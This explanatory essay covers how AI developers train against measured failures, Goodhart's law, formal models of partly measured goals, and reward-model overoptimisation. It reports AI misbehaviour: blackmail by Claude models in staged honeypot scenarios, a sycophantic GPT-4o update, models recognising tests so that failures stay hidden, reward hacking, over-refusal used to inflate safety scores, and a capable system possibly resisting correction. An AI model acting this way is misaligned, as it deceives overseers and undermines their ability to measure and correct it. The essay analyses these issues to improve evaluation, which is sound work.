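# Training AI systems against measured failures, and what happens to the failures nobody measures

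## What it means to train against a measured failure

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict text. Its developer then adjusts its behaviour in a second phase called post-training, much of which consists of fixing faults. When a model flatters its users, invents facts or helps with a request it should have refused, the developer builds a test for the fault, trains the model further and runs the test again. This procedure targets only the faults that somebody has built a test to detect. Researchers have only begun to gather evidence on what happens to the other faults in the meantime.

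A failure mode is a distinct way in which a model behaves badly. An instrument is anything that turns a failure mode into a number, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule), an audit, or a classifier that runs over real conversations. The measured gap is the difference between a model's score and the best possible score, and the headroom closed is the share of that gap that training removes. If training raises a model's score from 60 to 90 out of 100, the headroom closed is 75%. If the score drops below 60, the headroom closed is negative.

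### The loop, step by step

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes in some detail one cycle of measuring failures and training against them. The company had identified three areas in which ChatGPT sometimes responded badly to people in distress: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Staff wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired answers in each area and had outside clinicians review them. They then built tests, including a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each area. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance deliberately drew on cases that existing models did not handle well.

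On the mental-health set, the earlier version of GPT-5 gave compliant answers 27% of the time. OpenAI then trained the model further, partly with help from clinicians who wrote ideal responses. It also changed the product, for instance by routing some sensitive conversations to safer models. The updated model scored 92%, closing about 89% of the gap between the first score and 100%. OpenAI added two of the three areas to its standard tests for future releases, which already covered the third, suicide and self-harm.

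Other measurements of the same update produced different results. OpenAI estimated that undesired responses in mental-health conversations had fallen by 65% in real traffic. Clinicians who rated difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesired responses, although they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. For emotional reliance, the test set implies that undesired responses fell by about 94%, compared with an estimated 80% in traffic. For self-harm, the two figures are close, at 61% and 65%. None of these numbers is obviously the right one. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in roughly 0.01% of messages, so a small change in how the classifier detects them changes the traffic estimate considerably, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. All the figures also come from OpenAI, which trained the model.

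OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance. If the guides leave out some kind of harm, it will be missing from both the training and the evaluation.

### Three ways a score can enter

Developers can use a score directly as a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, a separate reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its score guides each small adjustment to the main model. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, including answers that merely exploit a quirk of the reward model. Developers can also use a test indirectly, by writing training examples that resemble it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did this after its models had blackmailed fictional engineers in staged scenarios. Anthropic's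 "obvious first step" was to generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the honeypot evaluations, staged tests that give a model an opportunity to misbehave and record whether it does.

A developer can also use a score to choose among candidates, training several versions and keeping the best. The test then influences the outcome only through that choice. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks and the model's starting scores, but never saw a test question. They proposed a training method, received a score from a separate evaluator and tried again. Trying many changes in turn and keeping those that raise the score is called hill-climbing. Selection is less direct than a training signal, but its effect accumulates over many rounds.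 Chen and colleagues point out that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores overstates the quality of the method behind it.

Finally, a score can serve as a check on a finished model. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* (May 2025) describes how, after training produces a candidate for release, staff run it through test sets and have experts try it out by hand. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains why such a check has to be separate from training. Engineers normally watch two curves, the reward and the model's statistical distance from its starting point. Both can look healthy while the quality of the answers, as people judge it, declines, and the paper describes this decline as invisible until somebody runs a separate evaluation.

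A target instrument is a test whose score developers use for training or repeated selection, and a held-out instrument is one they keep out of both. The same test can be either, depending on how people use it. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used Petri strictly as a final check. Petri is an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios for another and a judge model scores the conversation. In a later experiment in the same paper, on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the Petri score was what the agent was trying to raise. Their "held-out" benchmark also had a mixed role, because they used it to decide which of the leading methods would go on to the Petri audit. A developer can also turn a final check into a selection criterion by accident, by sending a model back for more training each time it fails and releasing the first version that passes.

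*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a March 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, argues that training against a detector of bad models is "doomed", but that throwing away the models that fail it is a good idea. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, concedes that training on a test makes it a worse test, but argues that the training may also produce more good models in the first place, and that this gain can outweigh the loss.

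### Goodhart's law

The worry behind these arguments is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once governments relied on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this idea to AI benchmarks and lists three ways a score can stop reflecting the ability it is meant to measure: training on public data that includes the test questions, selective reporting, and tuning a model to its raters' tastes.

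*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all involving a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that somebody optimises in place of the goal.

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors, so the goal turns out lower than the proxy suggested.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds.
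- Causal: the optimiser intervenes in a way that raises the proxy but breaks, or bypasses, its link with the goal.
- Adversarial: another agent with goals of its own manipulates the proxy, or exploits the fact that somebody relies on it.

These labels are easier to apply than to prove. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, treat them as candidate explanations that each need evidence of the proposed mechanism. They also require a second, independent measure of the goal before anyone claims divergence, because stronger optimisation sometimes helps the goal too, so a high score can reflect real improvement.

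### Omission

Goodhart's law concerns the quality of a measure, but even if every measure were perfect, some failures would still be missing from the score. A perfect test for flattery gives no information about invented facts unless the two happen to be correlated. Manheim and Garrabrant come close to this case when they consider a goal with several causes, only some of which the metric reflects, but they treat the omission as an additional source of error in the metric. A developer repairing a model is better off treating the two problems separately, because a flawed measure needs to be improved, while somebody has to notice that a measure is missing before it can be added.

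Developers do sometimes leave a failure unmeasured. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had no deployment evaluation tracking sycophancy, or excessive flattery, when it released an overly sycophantic update of GPT-4o in 2025. Some failures have no measure because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models to justify building one. Omitting a failure may also do more harm than just leaving it uncorrected. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that an optimised system will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out.

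### Four fates of an unmeasured failure

Training against measured failures may also reduce an unmeasured one by changing something the two have in common. This is called transfer. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, and it then behaved better in scenarios where it faced the dilemma itself and could act through software tools. Such evidence mostly shows improvement on a different test of the same failure mode or a closely related one, rather than on a failure mode that nobody had in mind.

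Behavior that the training doesn't cover may also stay as it was. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that something like this led to Claude 4's blackmail. Nearly all of the model's relevant safety training had consisted of ordinary chat. That had been enough for models that people used mainly for chat, but when Claude 4 worked as an agent with tools, it fell back on habits from its original training on text.

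Chen and colleagues warn that mitigating one failure can make another worse. When they addressed ten failures jointly, they rejected methods that had this side effect, as well as methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests. Refusing more requests is the easiest way to look safer on many safety tests, and a developer who doesn't count harmless refusals will mistake the better scores for progress.

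A failure may also become hidden because training has spoiled the test that might have revealed it. When Anthropic trained a model on scenarios resembling its honeypot evaluations, misbehaviour on those evaluations fell, but the results of held-out automated audits did not improve. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it reduces the ability to detect bad behaviour without substantially reducing the behaviour. Failures can also be hidden by evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, that the model recognised many of the company's alignment tests as tests. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of two released models that Anthropic had trained on honeypot-like scenarios, though this does not establish that the training caused the recognition. Anthropic's *Alignment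 Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on the general danger of "contamination or 'Goodharting'".

When a failure is hidden, people can find out less about it, but its actual rate may be stable or growing.

### An invented example with 45 failures

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 conversations contain 45 failures, of which the developer's instruments detect 35 and miss 10. Training cuts the measured failures by 90%, from 35 to 3.5. How many failures users still encounter then depends on what happens to the other 10.

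| Unmeasured failures | Measured | Unmeasured | Total | Fall in total | Unmeasured share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35 | 10 | 45 | – | 22% |
| Halve | 3.5 | 5 | 8.5 | 81% | 59% |
| Stay the same | 3.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 70% | 74% |
| Double | 3.5 | 20 | 23.5 | 48% | 85% |

The test report shows a 90% improvement regardless of how much the unmeasured failures fall. If they fall by a proportion *t*, the true improvement is (31.5 + 10*t*) / 45, or about 0.70 + 0.22*t*. This reaches 90% only if the unmeasured failures also fall by 90%.

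The training helps in all three cases. The unmeasured failures would have to more than quadruple, from 10 to 41.5, before users saw as many failures as they did before training. The biggest change is in the make-up of the remaining failures. Even when the unmeasured failures halve, they grow from less than a quarter of all failures to more than half, so further work with the same instruments has fewer and fewer failures left to reduce.

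The calculation makes two assumptions that favor the developer. The first is that the measured failures really fell by 90%. If Goodhart's law had inflated that figure and the real fall was only 65%, the total would fall by 51% instead of 70%, with the unmeasured failures unchanged. The second is that someone knows there are ten unmeasured failures. If there were 35 at the outset and they did not change, the developer would see the same test report, but the total would fall from 70 to 38.5, a drop of 45%.

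Hiding failures doesn't change these counts. Suppose an outside auditor would have found six of the ten unmeasured failures before training, but the trained model recognises her test scenarios and behaves well in them, so she finds only one. Users still encounter all ten, but the developer can now cite her audit to support the 90% figure.

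## Theoretical models of a goal that is only partly measured

In the example with 45 failures, the outcome for users depended on whether the ten unmeasured failures fell, stayed the same or grew. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of a closely related problem, in which somebody rewards only part of what they want. In most of these models, the unrewarded part gets worse because both parts draw on the same limited resource. In models where the two parts support each other, rewarding one improves both.

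### Optimising part of a goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of attributes. A person wants more of every attribute, but a resource constraint limits how much of them the world can contain at once. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The person cannot write down everything she cares about, so she gives an AI system a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The system then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy, within the constraint. For a language model, one attribute might be freedom from flattery and another freedom from invented facts, and the proxy would be the score on the developer's tests. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy measures the included attributes perfectly, so their model covers the omission of attributes but not errors in the score.

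Their Theorem 1 is that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound. Suppose the system has settled with one unmentioned attribute still above its lower bound. Lowering that attribute a little frees some of the resource and leaves the proxy unchanged. The system can then raise the proxy by spending the freed resource on a mentioned attribute, so it would not have settled in that state.

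The gains in the attributes the proxy includes may outweigh the losses in the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this trade-off with a system that recommends online content. The designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on a screen. The designers include only A and B in the proxy, and the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

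The table shows one possible path through this example. The starting point of (1, 1, 7, 7) and the lower bound of 0 are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Share of possible proxy gain | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 0% | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 66% | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 89% | 18.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 99% | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 100% | 14.1 |

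The proxy rises throughout. Utility also rises at first, because A and B start so low that increasing them uses little of the resource. Utility peaks at (5, 5, 5, 5), after which the losses in C and D outweigh the gains in A and B. The last step adds 0.14 to the proxy and reduces C and D by a combined 2.

Utility drops below its starting level only after the system has achieved about 99% of the possible proxy gain. A designer who stopped earlier would have gained utility, though possibly much less than the maximum. Other constraints would give different curves, but the example shows that the outcome can depend heavily on the last part of optimisation. Theorem 1 describes only where optimisation ends, and real training runs stop before that point.

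The change in utility also depends on the starting point. A system that began at (3, 3, 3, 3), with utility 12 and much of the resource unused, could end at the same (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). C and D would still fall to zero, but utility would rise by 2.1.

### When the loss has no limit

The damage in the table stops at 14.1 because C and D cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 concerns whether optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to a given level or below it, however bad that level is, provided that the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. They prove that this happens for every such proxy and every level if and only if the problem satisfies a condition called compactness, which means that, for any level of utility, the states that respect the resource constraint and reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set.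 Loosely, continuing to change the world in one direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns to every attribute, along with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the condition.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that this is the wrong condition. His main example has two attributes, x and y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. If the system starts at (2, 2), with utility 4, and neither attribute can fall below 0, optimising the proxy takes it to about (4.25, 0), with utility 4.25. The person ends up slightly better off even though compactness holds.

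If the lower bound of y is changed to −10, the system can raise x from 4.25 to 4.32 by letting y fall to −10, and utility ends at −5.7. If y had no lower bound, the system would keep lowering y for ever smaller gains in x. Compactness therefore shows only that optimisation would do harm if unmeasured attributes could fall far enough, and Neth considers it too weak to explain why harm actually occurs.

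This limits what Theorem 2 implies about AI failures. An attribute defined as the share of answers free of invented facts cannot fall below zero. The harm done by each failure may have no limit, or a very distant one. Whether unlimited loss is a sensible worry therefore depends on whether the attributes represent rates or consequences.

Neth also objects that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. In his example, he passes utility through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes all numbers into the range between 0 and 1 while preserving their order. Optimising the proxy still leads away from the best state to a corner, but compactness no longer holds. A condition meant to identify harmful optimisation shouldn't depend on the scale used for utility.

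He proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires that at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum in every feasible state with the highest possible utility. Combined with Theorem 1, this means that fully optimising the proxy cannot lead to the best outcome. The recommender example satisfies Minimal Balance because C and D are both 5 at the best point.

Actual Balance instead compares the outcome with the starting point. It requires that some unmentioned attribute starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Full optimisation then leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. Both conditions still hold after the sigmoid is applied, because they depend only on how states rank.

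Actual Balance is sufficient for such a loss but not necessary. In the recommender example, setting C alone to zero still allows A, B and D to reach 5.77 each, for a utility of 17.3. That is higher than the starting 16, so the condition fails, but optimizing the proxy still lowers utility to 14.1. A weaker condition would cover this case by requiring only that every state with *all* the unmentioned attributes at their minimum be worse than the start. Theorem 1 supports the same conclusion from this weaker condition, which also fits Neth's informal explanation better.

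For a language model, the weaker condition is that a model as bad as possible on every unmeasured failure would be worse than the current one, however well it did on the tests. This is probably true if one of those failures is helping with serious crimes, but it may not be if they are all minor irritations.

Neth also counts the loss in two ways. In the recommender example, the final state under the proxy is 1.9 below the start and 5.9 below the best possible state. The larger figure determines how much it is worth paying to measure and optimise the true goal. It stays at 5.9 even for the system that started at (3, 3, 3, 3) and gained from the proxy. A developer may therefore have good reason to pay to measure more of the goal even when training on the existing measurements has improved the model.

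### How strongly to reward the measurable part

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer's proxy determines everything the system does. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) considers a milder case, in which a worker would do some of the job well without any reward and an employer decides how much to pay for the part that can be measured. The paper begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well, which the tests didn't cover.

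Which side is right depends on how the tasks interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines two tasks as substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and as complements when it lowers that cost. Tasks that compete for a teacher's limited hours are substitutes. A bonus for test scores draws her towards basic skills, which makes each hour on higher-order thinking harder to spare, so she spends less time on it. If preparing a lesson on basic skills also makes higher-order thinking easier to teach, the tasks are complements, and the same bonus leads her to do more of both.

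Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus when one task cannot be measured at all. Let task 1 be basic skills and task 2 higher-order thinking, and let the teacher receive a fixed salary plus α for each point of the test score. In slightly simplified notation, the best α is

α = (v₁ − v₂ · c₁₂ / c₂₂) / (1 + rσ² (c₁₁ − c₁₂² / c₂₂))

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on each task. The terms c₁₁ and c₂₂ describe how quickly the marginal cost of each task rises as the teacher does more of it. The interaction term c₁₂ is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. The variance of the error in the test score is σ², and r is the teacher's aversion to risk.

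The formula is straightforward to check. The teacher works on each task until the marginal cost equals the pay, which is α for basic skills and zero for higher-order thinking. To keep the marginal cost of task 2 at zero, she has to change her effort on it by −c₁₂/c₂₂ for every extra unit of task 1. Each extra unit of basic-skills effort is therefore worth v₁ − v₂ · c₁₂/c₂₂ to the school, the top line of the formula, and costs the teacher α. To obtain that unit, the school must raise α by c₁₁ − c₁₂²/c₂₂. A higher α also makes her income depend more on luck, and the cost of this extra risk rises at a rate of rσ²α. At the best bonus the net gain equals the added cost of risk:

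v₁ − v₂ · c₁₂/c₂₂ − α = rσ²α (c₁₁ − c₁₂²/c₂₂)

Solving for α gives the formula above.

The best bonus depends heavily on how the tasks interact. For example, if v₁, v₂, c₁₁, c₂₂ and rσ² all equal 1 and the tasks do not interact, the best bonus is 0.5. It falls to 0.29 if the tasks are substitutes with c₁₂ = 0.5, and rises to 0.86 if they are complements with c₁₂ = −0.5. If c₁₂ = 0.5 and higher-order thinking is worth three times as much as basic skills, the best bonus is −0.29, so the school should in principle penalise good test scores. But a teacher could easily avoid the penalty by letting scores drop, so the school does best to offer no bonus. Offering no bonus can be best even if the test has no error.

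In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case, a homeowner hires a builder. She can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to her without them. All his tasks draw on the same pool of effort. Any bonus for punctuality makes him abandon courtesy and attention to detail, so she should pay a fixed fee. The result generously assumes that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide his time as she asks.

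They also cite evidence from firms that is consistent with the theory. Fast-food franchisees pay at most 10% of sales in royalties and keep the rest, whereas managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. A franchisee benefits from the long-term value of her restaurant, which is hard to measure. Because a manager doesn't benefit from that value, a large bonus for sales would give him a reason to neglect it.

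### From teachers to language models

A language model has no salary and no aversion to risk, so the formula doesn't apply directly. The closest equivalent of the bonus is how strongly training optimises the score on the target instrument, and the equivalent of unpaid effort is good behaviour that doesn't depend on being scored.

In Wang and Huang's model, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among many dimensions of quality. An unmeasured dimension receives the weight (1 − λ)w, where w is its true importance and λ is how strongly the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. A measured dimension receives (1 − λ)w + λr, where r is the reward attached to it. Unmeasured dimensions therefore always have the lowest weight relative to their importance, so the system gives them too little effort.

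The size of this effect depends on the parameters. Suppose there are four equally important dimensions, two of them measured, with w and r equal to 1, λ equal to one half, and quality growing with the square root of effort. An effort budget of 10 is then split into 4 for each measured dimension and 1 for each unmeasured one, when the best split would be 2.5 each. The unmeasured dimensions get less than half the effort they should, but total quality is about 5% lower, at 6.0 instead of 6.3.

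Wang and Huang's benchmark is the ideal split, not the system's condition before training. An earlier version that had divided a budget of 2 equally would have put 0.5 into each of the four dimensions, so the new version would be better on all of them. Their theorem therefore establishes that unmeasured failures improve less than they could have, not that training makes them worse.

Wang and Huang expect the shortfall to grow as systems gain tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality on which the system can fail, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools produce at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools produce at least 5,050. An evaluation budget that grows only in proportion to the number of tools will then cover a shrinking share of these dimensions. If Wang and Huang are right, the same model should do worse on unevaluated dimensions when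 it has more tools. They propose an experiment to test this but do not report one.

Under the counting argument, every pair of tools is a separate problem, but a single bad habit could cause trouble across thousands of pairs. Wang and Huang also reject scoring a whole task at once, because a single score covers only one dimension. This reasoning seems hasty. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, true utility is also a single number, but it depends on every attribute, so optimising it does no harm. A single score can therefore cover many dimensions, although such a score is difficult to build.

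### Whether failures compete or share causes

All the pessimistic results assume that improving one outcome uses up a resource that another outcome needs. That is plausible when the resource is space on a screen or a teacher's hours, but it is much less clear what resource honesty and avoiding flattery would compete for. Wang and Huang point out that a system's computation is finite, but they assume, without measuring, that quality dimensions compete for it.

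Some conflicts are more plausible. A model that is generally more ready to refuse requests gives less harmful help but also less useful help. Developers also have limited staff, so people building a test for flattery have less time to build other tests. Chen and colleagues studied ten failures and directly measured some of the trade-offs between them.

Other failures may have a common cause. Suppose a model both flatters users and invents facts because it has learned to produce whatever the reader seems to want. Training that weakens this habit will reduce both failures, even if the developer has a test for only one. The proof of Theorem 1 does not apply here, because the system cannot free resources for the measured attribute by letting the unmeasured one decline. Wang and Huang accept that unmeasured dimensions can benefit from effort on related ones. They maintain that some underinvestment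 remains as long as the relationship is imperfect, but do not prove it.

However, a common cause does not guarantee transfer, as a small invented example shows. There are four equally important failure modes and ten units of training effort. A unit spent on one failure alone improves it by 1 point, while a unit spent on the common cause improves each of the four by 0.4 points.

If the developer measures two of the failures, a narrow fix raises the score by 1 point per unit and the common fix by only 0.8, so training that maximises the score will produce narrow fixes. The measured failures improve by 10 points in total and the unmeasured ones do not improve, although the common fix would have produced 16 points across all four. If the developer adds a test for a third failure, the common fix raises the score by 1.2 points per unit, and training will produce it instead. Each of the four failures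 then improves by 4 points, including the one that still has no test.

In this example, transfer requires the common fix to be the most efficient way to raise the score. Adding tests makes that more likely, so a new test can help with failures that it does not measure. If the common fix were worth 0.6 points per failure, two tests would be enough, and nothing would be lost by leaving the other two failures unmeasured. This contradicts Wang and Huang's claim in a simple case where training uses only one fix. With diminishing returns, training would probably combine the two, and a smaller shortfall would remain.

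### Updating the proxy and limiting side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to require the system to leave every attribute the proxy omits exactly as it is. If the proxy also weighs the attributes it includes correctly, any increase in the proxy is an increase in true utility.

The restriction can prevent any improvement. At (1, 1, 7, 7) the recommender has used up its resource, so A and B cannot rise unless C or D falls, and utility stays at 16. From (3, 3, 3, 3), where it has resource to spare, A and B can rise to 6.4 each. Utility then reaches 18.8, compared with 14.1 if the system were free to sacrifice C and D. The restriction is hard to apply in practice because it requires holding constant something that nobody measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this difficulty when the unmentioned attributes are numerous and unknown. In post-training, developers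 can penalise a model's statistical distance from its starting point, but this discourages desirable changes as well as side effects.

The other remedy is to update the proxy over time. The person inspects the world at regular intervals and either gives the system a new proxy or switches it off. This fails against a system that destroys large amounts of an attribute the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in the proxy, because the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which reduces the omitted attributes only as far as gains in the proxy require.

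If the system is efficient, the person should put the attributes with the highest sensitivity into the proxy, where sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resource spent. In the recommender example, an attribute with value *s* has sensitivity 1/(2*s*). At the start this is 0.5 for A and B but only 0.07 for C and D, so the designers were right to begin with A and B. When the system reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities equal 0.1. The designers should stop there, because raising A and B further would lower C and D, which would then have the higher sensitivity.

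This procedure guarantees improvement as long as the system moves slowly enough between inspections, but it doesn't guarantee the best result. At (1, 1, 1, 9.8), for instance, three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so designers who can include only two attributes in the proxy lose their guarantee, with utility at 12.8 out of a possible 20. To reach the best state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two remedies by always including the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy and having the system hold everything else constant.

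Neth objects that this requires the person to know the sensitivity of every attribute in every state, and so to be able to measure everything she values, in which case she would hardly need a proxy. The objection does more damage to the guarantee than to the general practice of updating the proxy. When OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests, it needed only to recognise that this failure had become important enough to include, without completely ranking ChatGPT's failures.

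Neth's own suggestion requires less information. The person optimises the best proxy she has, stops when true utility begins to fall, and then looks for a better proxy, so she only has to know whether things are getting better or worse. He concedes that even this may be difficult, because optimisation can have delayed effects and things can get worse for unrelated reasons.

In the recommender example, the right time to stop is also hard to notice. Utility peaks at 20, when the system has made 66% of the possible proxy gain and the proxy is still rising. At 89% of the gain, utility has fallen only to 18.8, and a rough impression of whether things are improving could easily miss that decline. A held-out instrument could detect it, but only if it responds to diversity or well-being. Scores on a second test of revenue and engagement would keep rising to the end.

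## Statistical arguments on selecting by a score and training on it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out errors in the score. The effect of these errors depends mainly on how common very large ones are and whether the developer uses the score only to sort finished models or also to train them.

### The best of 150 candidates

Suppose a developer trains 150 versions of a model and tests each once. Each version's score is S = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is an error independent of Q. Both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because the variances of independent quantities add, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

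The highest of 150 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.65 on average, so the winning score is about 1.41 × 2.65, or 3.7. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any given score, and the winner's expected true quality is about 1.9. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it is why Chen and colleagues are cautious about the best of their roughly 150 scores.

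Selection was still worthwhile, because a version chosen at random would have an expected quality of 0, and even a perfect test would have raised that only to 2.65. If the error has variance σ², the winner's expected quality is 2.65/√(1 + σ²), so a more accurate test leads to a better choice. Averaging four independent runs of the test cuts σ² to 0.25 and raises the winner's expected quality to 2.4, although its score drops to 3.0. If the developer instead trained 1,000 versions and tested each once, the winner would score 4.6, but its expected quality would be 2.3, slightly lower than with 600 tests on 150 versions.

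Under these assumptions, selecting harder widens the gap between score and quality but never makes the result worse. The developer can measure the gap by testing the winner again, which gives 1.9 on average, but only if the errors change from one run to the next. A version that scored well by exploiting a quirk in the questions will score about 3.7 again. A held-out instrument therefore has to differ from the target instrument in whatever produces the errors.

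### When very large errors are common

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of strong selection depends on this rarity. They also assume that the score equals the goal plus an independent error, but they vary the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases.

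In the following example, the candidates' true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the exponential errors have an average of 0.1. The power-law errors are at least 0.1, and their probability density is proportional to the error raised to the power −3.5. The table shows a candidate's expected true quality at each score.

| Score | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
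|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

A score of 2 could come from an excellent candidate with an error of 1 or a terrible one with an error of 2. With normal errors, the larger error is so much less likely that the candidate is almost certainly excellent. In practice nobody would see such a score, because even an error of 1 is ten standard deviations. With exponential errors, each additional 0.1 of error reduces the probability by the same factor, however large the error already is, so a higher score gives no further information about quality. With power-law errors, an error of 10 is not much less likely than an error of 9, so a score of 10 could have come from almost any candidate. As the score rises, expected quality falls back towards 0.5, the average before selection.

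El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the plateau a weak Goodhart's law and the decline a strong one. In the power-law example, the top tenth of candidates by score have an average quality of 0.90, but the top 1 in 150 average 0.74 and the top 1 in 700 average 0.64, so a developer who selects more strictly ends up with worse models. The developer would see nothing alarming about the test beforehand, because the correlation between score and quality across all candidates is 0.89.

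El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is that if the correlation is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is about half of all candidates at a correlation of 0.9, and 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule seems too strict, because in the example here average quality keeps improving until the developer keeps only about the top 10%. But a correlation measured on ordinary candidates is poor evidence about extreme ones.

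Most safety tests report a percentage, which limits how large an error can be, but a similar problem can arise at the top of the scale. If one version in 1,000 gets a perfect score by cheating and the others never score above 98%, a developer who picks the highest scorer from several thousand versions will very probably pick one that cheated.

The outlook is worse if errors depend on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which stricter selection lowers expected quality without limit, although the average error is zero at every level of quality, because the worst candidates' errors have the heaviest tails. A model that would deceive its testers could resemble those candidates, since its score can be wrong by much more than an honest model's.

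*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses these results to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Because training data are finite and objectives are imperfect, some discrepancy always remains between what a developer intends and what the model does. Nobody knows the tail of that discrepancy's distribution or can locate in advance the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm. The paper concludes that the harmful case is plausibly the default.

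That goes further than their premises allow. Not knowing how heavy the tail is doesn't make a heavy tail likely, and if nobody can locate the breaking point, it is hard to say where the limit should be. A developer with a suitable held-out test can also notice a decline once it has begun. Maier and colleagues answer that a sufficiently capable system might by then resist correction, so their case depends on a claim about future systems as well as on statistics.

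### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) reports the classic measurements of this effect in language models. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They then optimised a language model against imperfect reward models and tracked how the gold model scored the answers.

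They measured the amount of optimisation by the model's statistical distance from its starting point, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence K. The gold reward at first rose roughly with √K and then declined. With d for √K, the curve for reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and on how much data it learned from. Setting the derivative, α − β log d − β, to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The curve is fairly flat around that point. At half the peak distance the model already has 85% of the maximum gain, and at twice the distance it still has 61%. The gain disappears entirely at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Stopping somewhat early therefore costs little, and stopping somewhat late is not a disaster either.

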